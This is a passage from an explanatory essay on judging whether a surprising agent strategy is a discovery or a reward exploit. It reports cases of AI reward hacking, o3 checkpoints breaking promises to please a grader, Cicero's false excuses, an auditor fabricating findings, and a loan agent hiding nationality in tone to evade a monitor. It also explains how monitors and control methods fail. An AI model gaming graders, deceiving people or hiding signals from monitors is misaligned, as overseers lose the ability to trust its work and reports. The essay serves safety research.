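| Large language models as judges | 62 | 44 |
| Small network trained with reasoning | 83 | 9 |
| Small network trained on actions only | not tested | 23 |

The first two rows come from somewhat different sets of runs. On the set Belenky and colleagues used for their network, the judge caught 71% with the reasoning. Their network has only 14 million parameters, and they estimate it costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge.

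The network trained on actions was best at detecting exploits that required an unusual command, such as a search for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. It missed hacks that involved only ordinary file browsing, because honest agents browse files too. A judge who has only the log can therefore recognise some exploits with confidence but cannot rule out exploits in the other runs.

The advantage of having the reasoning may be smaller than it appears in the table. Only the hacking runs had gone through the rewriting, so a detector could partly be recognising the rewriter's style. Even the best detector in the table raises many false alarms when hacks are rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 are hacks, it will flag about 8 of them along with 50 honest runs, so someone still has to read the flagged runs.

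Agents do not always write down what they notice. In BAITBENCH, for example, they named the shortcut or questioned the method in only 59% of the exploits. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic checked the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Reasoning text can also become unreliable evidence once developers train against it, because a model may learn to change what it writes without changing what it does.

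Treating an agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis is safer than treating it as proof that the agent did or did not use an exploit. If the agent writes that it solved a task with a general method, the judge can check the log for signs that it opened the answers, then remove the answers and run the task again.

### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A coding model may write the code its user wants because the user wants it, or because the model expects a grader to reward that code. The code is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

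Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor test because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. Some of these documents concerned list comprehensions and for-loops, which are two ways to build a list in Python. One copy of a model was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards list comprehensions and users who prefer for-loops, and a second copy was trained on the reverse. The documents never described how models behaved, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate.

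The two preferences have to conflict. In early experiments that stated only one preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to list comprehensions might have been trying to please its users.

Let p₁ be the rate of a behaviour in the copy that believes the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it, and p₂ the rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. The researchers measure the difference in log-odds:

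$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model favors the grader. To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

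The researchers then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking that promise. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

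| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style. Comparisons between parties other than the grader changed little, so the models had not just become more responsive to any stated preference. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

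These results come from intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, not the model that OpenAI released, and mainly cover programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that the documents favoured one party in some way they had not noticed. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

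Knowing a model's motive helps predict what it will do next, though it doesn't determine whether a finished piece of work is an exploit. A reward-seeking model does good work when the grader is accurate. If the grader is faulty, the model will aim for what looks correct, and if there is no grader, nothing makes it do what the developers intended. Safety tests have graders too, so good results on them are weaker evidence about such a model. Retraining may not help, since the model may learn only what one particular grader rewards. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A judge who saw only those runs would have had little reason to expect what it did under the opposite belief.

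### When experts disagree

When no experiment can separate the explanations, a judge may have to ask an expert whether an unfamiliar idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on such questions. A language model wrote research proposals, and four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

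Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Among revised preferences they were strongly confident in, the figure was 68%. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others happened because someone had misread the proposal. Judges can catch such mistakes by writing down their verdicts separately and then comparing their reasons.

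For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Experts would agree on an estimated 77% of these pairs, so even when one expert was confident and saw a large difference, another would have disagreed nearly a quarter of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. That is weak evidence of skill, because with only 92 pairs, random guessing would typically score within about 5 percentage points of 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

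The benchmark measures only agreement with experts, because its labels are not based on how the projects turned out. A reader in the *TASTE* discussion thread on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with the researchers could in principle have picked the better project, just as AlphaGo was right about Move 37 when many experts were wrong. But near-chance scores are no reason to trust a model's opinion over an expert's. For now, language models are more useful for finding the command that opened an answer file than for deciding whether a new idea is good.

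## Checking for harms and limits that nobody wrote down

People may refuse to use a strategy even if it does well on an independent measure, works on real hardware and has a clear explanation. They usually refuse because it damages something that no measure included. Google DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion produced such a strategy.

### Holding a plasma with the wrong coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma is unstable, and without constant correction it would touch the wall, lose its energy and damage the vessel. Engineers at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years developing a system with separate controllers for the coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced it with one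 neural network that sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. They trained the network in a simulator and rewarded it for keeping the plasma's position, shape and current close to their targets.

Martin Riedmiller, who leads a team at DeepMind, told the podcast TalkRL that the first controller to work on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds, about as long as an experiment lasts. The physicists were in awe because they had not thought this possible. But the controller used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked DeepMind not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something.

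Riedmiller says that a human engineer would never have used the coils this way. DeepMind's designers did not know about the problem, so they did not account for it in training. The reward was also badly suited to revealing wear that builds up over many experiments. At 10,000 commands a second, the discount factor of 0.99 in the published experiments gives a horizon of a hundredth of a second, and every simulated episode ended within one second.

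Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the coils from the agent's controls and retrained it. Riedmiller describes a constraint not to use the coils "in that way", which could also mean that the agent could still use them, but only in certain ways. In both accounts, the new controller found another way to hold the plasma.

That success made the decision easier. Suppose a strategy gains G per use over the best acceptable alternative, and each use has a chance q of causing damage that costs C. It is worth using only if

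$$G>qC$$

The reward included the gain G but not q or C. Another strategy also did the job, so G was probably small, and even a slight risk to the machine was enough to rule out the first strategy.

### Conventions and limits

Some of the controllers learned in the same project departed from another convention of tokamak engineering. Control systems typically keep the ohmic coils, which drive current through the plasma, strictly separate from the poloidal field coils, which position and shape it. These controllers used a varying mixture of both to drive the current, which Degrave and colleagues list among their further findings. They also describe a controller that only had to maintain the plasma's position and current. Without being told to, it made the plasma less elongated, which removed a vertical instability.

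The physicists rejected one use of the coils and published the other, but both departed from normal practice, so unfamiliarity does not explain the decision. Keeping the coils separate is a *convention*, a usual way of doing a job. People often adopt a convention because it makes the work easier to plan or teach, and breaking it does no harm if the job still gets done. An unstated limit, by contrast, protects something people value, such as a machine, a person's safety or trust. Neither appears in the reward, and an expert may be equally startled when an agent breaks either one.

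To tell a beneficial surprise from an exploit, a judge can ask who the strategy harms, what happens when it is used repeatedly, and whether the people affected would agree to it once they understood it.

| Question | Coils under strain | Mixture of coils |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | The centre that runs the machine | Nobody, as far as anyone reported |
| What happens under repeated use? | A part may break | No known harm |
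| Do those affected agree? | No, they asked DeepMind to stop | Yes, they helped to publish it |

An expert usually has to answer the question about repeated use, because a short test reveals little about rare damage. If a strategy runs n times without breaking anything, the risk per use could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs. Riedmiller's team got three or four attempts on one day and then waited a week. At that rate, the test would take at least 14 years, so the physicists were right not to wait for a breakage. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the risk from wear rises with use.

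Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward, which gives the algorithm as much freedom as possible to reach the desired outcome. This is good advice about conventions, because a reward that required separate coils would have ruled out the mixture. It does not apply to limits, and the team wrote down the ones they knew. For example, a simulated episode ended with a large penalty if the agent exceeded the maximum coil current. Mechanical strain was missing because the people who knew about it did not help write the list.

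### A humanoid that moved on its hips

A rule adopted for convenience can also end up enforcing a limit. Researchers who train simulated humanoids to walk usually end an episode when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because penalties for thrashing on the floor after a fall would otherwise obscure the value of the good steps before it.

Dharna and colleagues recount how Sumeet Batra and colleagues deliberately removed this cutoff. Their algorithm looked for as many different ways of moving as possible, and classified them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. A share of zero seemed impossible for a robot that had to move along the ground. Without the cutoff, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips. It held its torso and hands in the air, and its feet almost never touched the ground.

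Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploit of a weakness in the environment, which is right if the purpose is to build a robot that walks upright. But Batra's team had removed the cutoff to see what else was possible. For them the result was a finding, because it showed that a region of their map they had thought empty contained a working gait.

The cutoff had kept the robot upright even though the reward didn't include standing. A designer who removes a convention should therefore check what else it was preventing. In this case the harm was confined to a simulation. On a real robot, repeated use of the gait would probably damage the hips, and the robot's owner might reject the gait for the same reason the physicists rejected the strained coils.

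### Risk and deception in Diplomacy

A strategy may also increase the chance of a very bad result. Diplodocus, the program that filled Germany with fleets, plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation, and its openings left little margin for error. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later fought its way back and ended in an extremely strong position.

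Training can favour such play. Suppose a cautious opening earns 30 points every time, while a bold one earns 60 points in two games out of three and nothing in the third, for an average of 40. An agent trained on expected return will prefer the bold opening, because expected return includes no penalty for variation. A person who plays a long series and wants the highest total should also choose the bold opening, but someone who has one game and needs at least 20 points should choose the cautious one.

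A wide safety margin is therefore a limit, not just a convention, when the occasional loss falls on someone other than the person who wants the higher average, or when a single failure, such as a broken tokamak, would prevent further attempts.

Markus Zijlstra, the expert who refused to copy the full German opening, did adopt part of the program's approach. When under attack, he now pushes into areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of prioritising his home centres. He says this helped him match the program for a long time in one tournament.

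Zijlstra also faced the program as an opponent. In one game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of his Austrian home centres. It then gave his units support that had no tactical use, which he took as an offer to cooperate. He left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. The attack harmed Zijlstra, but he had chosen to play a game in which players may betray each other.

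Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, is harder to judge because it negotiates in ordinary language. Its designers kept its messages consistent with its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for this: a player caught lying loses other players' trust. Cicero generated several messages that were honest about its intentions, and a filter removed any that would weaken its position. If it planned to attack an ally, the filter removed all of them, so Cicero stayed silent.

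In the next round, Cicero would quite often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players who said the same after a silence. Other players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Dharna and colleagues describe these apologies as attempts to repair a relationship after a betrayal. Zijlstra's account is milder, since he says Cicero used them especially with players it had just annoyed but was still working with.

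The silence and the excuse should be judged separately. Declining to answer is an ordinary negotiating tactic. The excuse was false, and a rule that matched messages to plans did not cover it because it was a claim about the past. Even one false excuse is a failure if the designers wanted a program that tells the truth, but not if they wanted honesty only to keep allies and the excuse worked.

Repeated use is informative here too, because it shows that the excuse depends on the other player not understanding it. Once that player recognises the pattern, the excuse stops working. Diplomacy players accept some deception, but the same excuse would break a limit if a company's program gave it to customers who asked why it had ignored their complaint, because those customers do not accept deception.

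### Head-on gun passes

Many professions have rulebooks that already state the relevant limits, but an agent's designers may never have read them. A 2020 contest of simulated air battles shows how to use one. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the contest to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered agents, and the one from Heron Systems won. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

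The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how the agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times.

Human pilots are not allowed to use Heron's tactic in training. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, which contains rules for a training jet, requires pilots to keep 500 feet apart and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Other Navy training material bars gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose, to avoid collisions.

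However, that does not make the tactic an exploit. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* states that the 500-foot rule is for training and that pilots in a real fight must consider their adversary. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) also contains training rules that crews must follow, but it leaves room for a pilot's judgement in situations it does not clearly define. A judge who finds a broken rule should therefore look up the reason for the rule and check whether that reason still applies.

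One reason for keeping a distance is to prevent accidents, which matters less if nobody is on board. The Center for Public Integrity points out another reason, which is that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Debris can wreck an uncrewed aircraft's engine just as easily, so this reason still applies in combat. The judge should check whether the simulator includes debris, because if it doesn't, the agent had no reason to avoid it.

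The margin also depends on good information. Two aircraft flying head-on at 400 knots each approach each other at about 1,350 feet per second. If one aircraft's information about the other is a tenth of a second old, the position is wrong by about 135 feet, more than the agent's smallest margin. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that displays in the simulation gave the human pilot the opponent's range and closing speed to match the information the agent received. A real aircraft would have to get these from sensors.

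People who knew the field judged the tactic differently. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival agent, treats the head-on shots as a difficult skill that the agent learned on its own and fighter pilots do not typically use. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that the agent could be adjusted to give its own safety more weight, but adds that a tactic that frightens pilots can still be effective.

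Much of this disagreement depends on who would be in the aircraft. Peter Singer, a defence writer quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, suggested using AI pilots to absorb enemy fire and shield human ones. A commander with that purpose might accept Heron's losses. If each fight ended with one aircraft destroyed, the agent lost about one fight in 14, and a person on board would have roughly an even chance of surviving ten fights. The programme that followed the contest did put people in the cockpit. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that had built the simulation, reports that the Secretary of the Air Force later flew in an F-16 piloted by AI.

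### Would this standard have condemned Move 37?

A sceptic could object that "intention" is too vague a standard. Nobody had intended AlphaGo to play Move 37, so a judge who rejected everything unintended would have rejected the move.

This objection works only if "intention" means the planned method rather than the intended outcome. The move broke a convention against shoulder hits on the fifth line, but it broke no rule of Go. It put Lee Sedol at a disadvantage, but he had agreed to face any legal move. Players can repeat it without harming anyone, and nobody who came to understand it asked DeepMind to prevent such moves. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction when they call for systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions."

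The sceptic might answer that experts can always invent a limit afterwards. A Go teacher who disliked Move 37 could have said that it violated the spirit of the game. A judge can guard against this by asking the expert what the strategy would damage and how anyone could tell. Nobody could check the teacher's complaint this way. The physicists had an answer, because engineers can measure strain on a machine. If the measurements had shown that the coils could withstand the strain, the physicists would have had little reason to keep the ban.

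This defence still leaves some vagueness. No instrument can measure trust or fair play, and the verdict on Cicero's excuse depends on how much people value them. In such cases the judge has to rely on what the affected people say, and they may disagree.

### Whose intention counts

DeepMind designed the tokamak agent's reward, but the physicists' objection counted because the Swiss Plasma Center would have had to repair the machine. Designers cannot accept a harm on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

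A harm counts against a surprising behavior unless the person harmed accepted that kind of harm beforehand, for example by agreeing to the rules of a game. Lee Sedol would presumably have preferred AlphaGo to play badly, but he accepted that he might lose when he agreed to the match.

A majority vote is not always enough either. Suppose a traffic system saves 90 drivers one minute each by holding ten others on a ramp for eight minutes. The total delay falls by ten minutes and most drivers would approve, but the ten on the ramp never agreed to the wait. Dharna and colleagues argue that the choice of whose values an AI system should follow is not purely technical and should be made democratically. They cite Koster and colleagues (2022), who trained agents to propose rules for a group and then had people vote on the outcomes. They also recognise that majority rule must be balanced against protections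 for minorities. A judge should therefore record who objected and what they stood to lose, as well as how many people approved.

Verdicts can also change, as when the physicists admired the tokamak strategy and then asked DeepMind never to repeat it. Riedmiller nevertheless says that it led to an interesting physical insight they had not had before. The strategy was unacceptable for running the machine but useful for understanding it, so a record that labeled it only an "exploit" would have left out that insight.

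The rules a judge consults also change. The Air Force replaced its 2012 training rules in July 2020 and amended the new ones within a year. Anyone who judges a strategy should therefore record the date, the purpose they assumed and the people who would bear the harm. If an aircraft that used to fly with nobody aboard is going to carry a pilot, somebody has to judge its tactics again.

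## Choosing a response and retraining without losing discoveries

A judge may run all these tests and still get conflicting results. They then have to decide how likely the strategy is to be a discovery, what to do with it, and whether to retrain the agent.

### Combining test results

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of surprising high-scoring strategies are discoveries and the rest are exploits. A test passes 90% of discoveries and 10% of exploits. Out of 1,000 surprising strategies, 180 of the 200 discoveries pass, but so do 80 of the 800 exploits. A strategy that passes therefore has a 69% chance (180/260) of being a discovery. A second test, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, would pass 162 of those 180 discoveries and 8 of the 80 exploits, so a strategy that passes both tests has a 95% chance (162/170) of being a discovery.

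The calculation is simpler in odds. If D stands for a discovery and E for an exploit, each independent result multiplies the odds by one factor:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid D)}{P(\text{result}\mid E)}$$

Here the odds start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A pass multiplies the odds by 9 and a failure divides them by 9, so one pass and one failure return the judge's probability to 20%.

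The second test adds little if it has the same flaw as the first. Suppose both tests use video of a robot hand from the same angle, and 72 of the 80 exploits and 171 of the 180 discoveries that passed the first test also pass the second. The probability that a passing behavior is a discovery rises only from 69% to 70%. A judge who treated the tests as independent and multiplied the odds by 9 again would put it at 95%.

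Requiring a strategy to pass every test also loses discoveries. Two independent tests would reject 38 of the 200 discoveries, and five would reject 82. With two tests, the judge can instead drop only the 650 strategies that fail both, since just two of them are discoveries. The judge can then run a third test on the 180 strategies that passed one test and failed the other, which include 36 discoveries.

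The starting odds depend on the agent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and at least 10% for several other models. If each agent also made a discovery in 1% of its runs (an invented figure), 92% of GPT-6.2 Astra's surprises that passed one test would be discoveries. For a model that cheats in at least 10% of runs, at most 47% would be.

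### Adopt, limit, repair or reject

The judge can adopt the strategy, adopt it within limits, reject it, or repair the reward or environment and retrain. Let p again be the chance of an exploit, C_E the cost of accepting one and C_D the cost of losing a discovery. Adopting costs pC_E on average, and rejecting costs (1 − p)C_D. Limits, such as a lower top speed or human approval for each use, leave a share a of the harm and give up a share b of the benefit, so their average cost is

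$$p\,a\,C_E+(1-p)\,b\,C_D$$

Suppose that an exploit would be nine times as bad as a lost discovery, and that limits would remove 90% of the harm and 30% of the benefit. With the cost of a lost discovery set at 1, the average costs in the example above are:

| Independent tests passed | Chance of an exploit | Adopt | Adopt within limits | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 7.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
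| One | 31% | 2.77 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Two | 4.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Three | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Rejection has the lowest expected loss when the chance of an exploit is above 44%, and full adoption does when it is below about 4%. If the two errors were equally harmful, adoption would have the lowest expected loss up to a 25% chance.

Limits on an agent's actions are useful only if they contain the harm. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the examples of an agent that manages a data centre within a safe range of settings and a computer-using agent that cannot permanently delete files. They warn that such limits work only where designers know which actions are dangerous, because in the real world there are usually many ways to reach the same result.

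If an expert has shown that a strategy breaks an unstated limit, passing more performance tests can't make up for it. Those tests measure something else, and the strategy has failed part of the intended outcome.

Rejecting a policy is enough if nobody will train it further. If training continues, or other agents will learn in the same environment, the exploit is likely to return, so the designers need to fix the flaw that allows it.

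### Repairs and their side effects

A fault left in a training environment can affect how a model behaves on other tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the standard model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when Anthropic told the model it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had refused.

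The first fix for an exploit may create a new one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to find hidden behaviours they had planted in other models. They tried one reward based on how concerning the auditor's findings were and another based on whether it found the planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this was harder to game.

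They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The final version, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality. Designers who repair a reward against exploits need a similar set of harmless cases, made up of valid but unusual solutions that should still score well.

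Researchers can sometimes predict what a new reward will do before they retrain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adapts an equation from population genetics. Let L be the log-odds of a behaviour, and g the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With each batch of training, L changes by

$$\Delta L=\kappa\eta\,g$$

where κη is a constant that the researchers fitted on a single run. Suppose the change is 0.05 per batch. A behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts then reaches 50% after 92 batches. If the new reward turns the change into −0.05, the behaviour falls to 0.01% in the same time.

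Predicted and actual reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 training runs. Measurements taken before reinforcement learning also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different rewards. Designers could use the same method to check whether a planned repair would remove a discovery, but they can't measure a strategy that nobody has seen yet.

A repair can also remove habits it was not meant to change. In one experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers gave the actions a trait that correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, as the Price equation from evolutionary biology predicts. A useful habit can therefore disappear because attempts that include it score lower under the new reward, even if that reward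 does not penalise the habit.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of repairing one fault at a time, designers can penalise an agent for moving away from a policy they trust. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, the measure of difference between policies that Gao and colleagues used. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty chooses an action y with probability

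$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the trusted policy and r the proxy reward. Suppose the trusted policy tries a strategy once in a million attempts, and the strategy earns 1 point more than anything else. With β = 0.2, the new policy uses it 0.015% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is about 2%, and with β = 0.05 it is almost 100%. The figures are the same for discoveries and exploits, so a strong penalty suppresses both and a weak one lets both through.

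Farquhar and colleagues point out that a policy's distance from the trusted policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise it is. Designers also find it hard to set the penalty's strength if they cannot detect the exploit it is meant to prevent.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes a more selective method that trains several estimates of each action's value, collects several ratings of the action, and gives the reward less weight where the estimates or ratings disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in the paper's benchmarks, which used simulated raters instead of people.

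The method assumes that rewards are less accurate where there is more disagreement. But an untried manoeuvre is also likely to produce disagreement, so the method would give less weight to a discovery too. An exploit that fools every rater, like the gripper that only appeared to hold an object, would keep its full reward.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Many possible true rewards have the same correlation r with the proxy. For each policy, the method works out which of them would make the policy look worst, then trains the agent to do as well as possible in that case. With Δ as the gain in proxy return and D as the χ² divergence from the reference policy,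 both in the units used earlier, the worst-case change in true return is

$$r\,\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-\Delta^2}$$

For r = 0.8, Δ = 1.5 and D = 4, this guarantees an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.38 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The guarantee falls to zero at D = 6.25. Liu and colleagues report that their training method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

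The drawback is that rare strategies need very high proxy returns. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time on some manoeuvre and a new policy spends all its time on it. D is then 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and with r = 0.8 the proxy return would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the method could guarantee any improvement. If the reference policy never performs the manoeuvre, the correlation gives no information about it, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Assuming the worst is sensible for an untested manoeuvre near people, but it would have ruled out many of the discoveries described so far.

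A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Designers can see which weights a policy performs worst under. This version may also leave more room for discoveries, because what designers learn about the weights from the reference policy also applies to manoeuvres that policy has never tried. This advantage disappears if the harm comes from a feature that nobody listed, such as the strain on the tokamak's coils.

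### Rewarding steps that an overseer can follow

MONA, the method that gives Farquhar and colleagues' paper its title, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets exploits that take several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that arrives later. Ordinary training reinforces an action for all the reward that follows, but MONA uses only

$$r^{I}+r^{A}$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the action led to. If an early step makes a later exploit possible, the exploit's reward never reinforces that step. The agent learns the step only if the overseer thinks it is useful, so the method can work even if the overseer would not recognise the exploit.

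Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. A grader checked that each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

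In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always matched it. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The agent had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. In one example, it called a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio very low, but wrote that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income".

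The researchers then changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same, at about the best score possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box raised the total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but it could still look far enough ahead to succeed without learning to block the camera.

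The protection depends on calculating approval without using outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary, and the exploit returned.

MONA can produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. If approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after each action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. But the agent learns to value a plan only as far as the overseer can see its value. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach this way, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

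MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write the expected answers directly into its code. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They suggest it for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

Ordinary training does not always find the exploit that designers fear. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction where they expected two agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including opening bids used as secret signals, but always went back to ordinary bidding. Restricting agents in such an environment could block discoveries without preventing any harm.

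### Loopholes that agents outgrow

Sometimes an agent stops using a loophole even though no one has fixed it. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a case from the video game Minecraft, known as phantom crafting, in which the agent abandoned the loophole once it could achieve the fuller goal.

For example, suppose a loophole reliably earns 5 points and the full task earns 100. An agent that completes the task in 2% of attempts averages 2 points per attempt, so it scores more by using the loophole until its success rate passes 5%. If the agent is in a simulator and the full task does earn more, the designers can wait for it to switch. But an agent that spends all its time on the loophole may never become good enough at the task to do so.

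Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how agents get stuck like this. In the simplest case they consider, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and A(y) is its advantage, here its reward minus the average. Take an invented model that gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16. The excellent answer's score grows at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about 12 times as fast.

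If the designers give the mediocre answer no reward, the average falls to 0.01, and only the excellent answer's score grows. The new reward is less accurate, because the mediocre answer has some value, but it can lead to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and that scoring them too low can therefore speed up learning. They also find that partial credit can slow learning if the model starts out much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

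Other reward errors have a negligible effect, at least for a while, because the starting policy almost never gives the answers they apply to. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the starting probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a loophole that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward quality that took these effects into account usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but their predictions were sometimes still poor. Designers also need to know which answers are mediocre. If they withhold reward from an odd first step toward a discovery, the same mechanism will steer the agent away from it.

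### What varied training encourages

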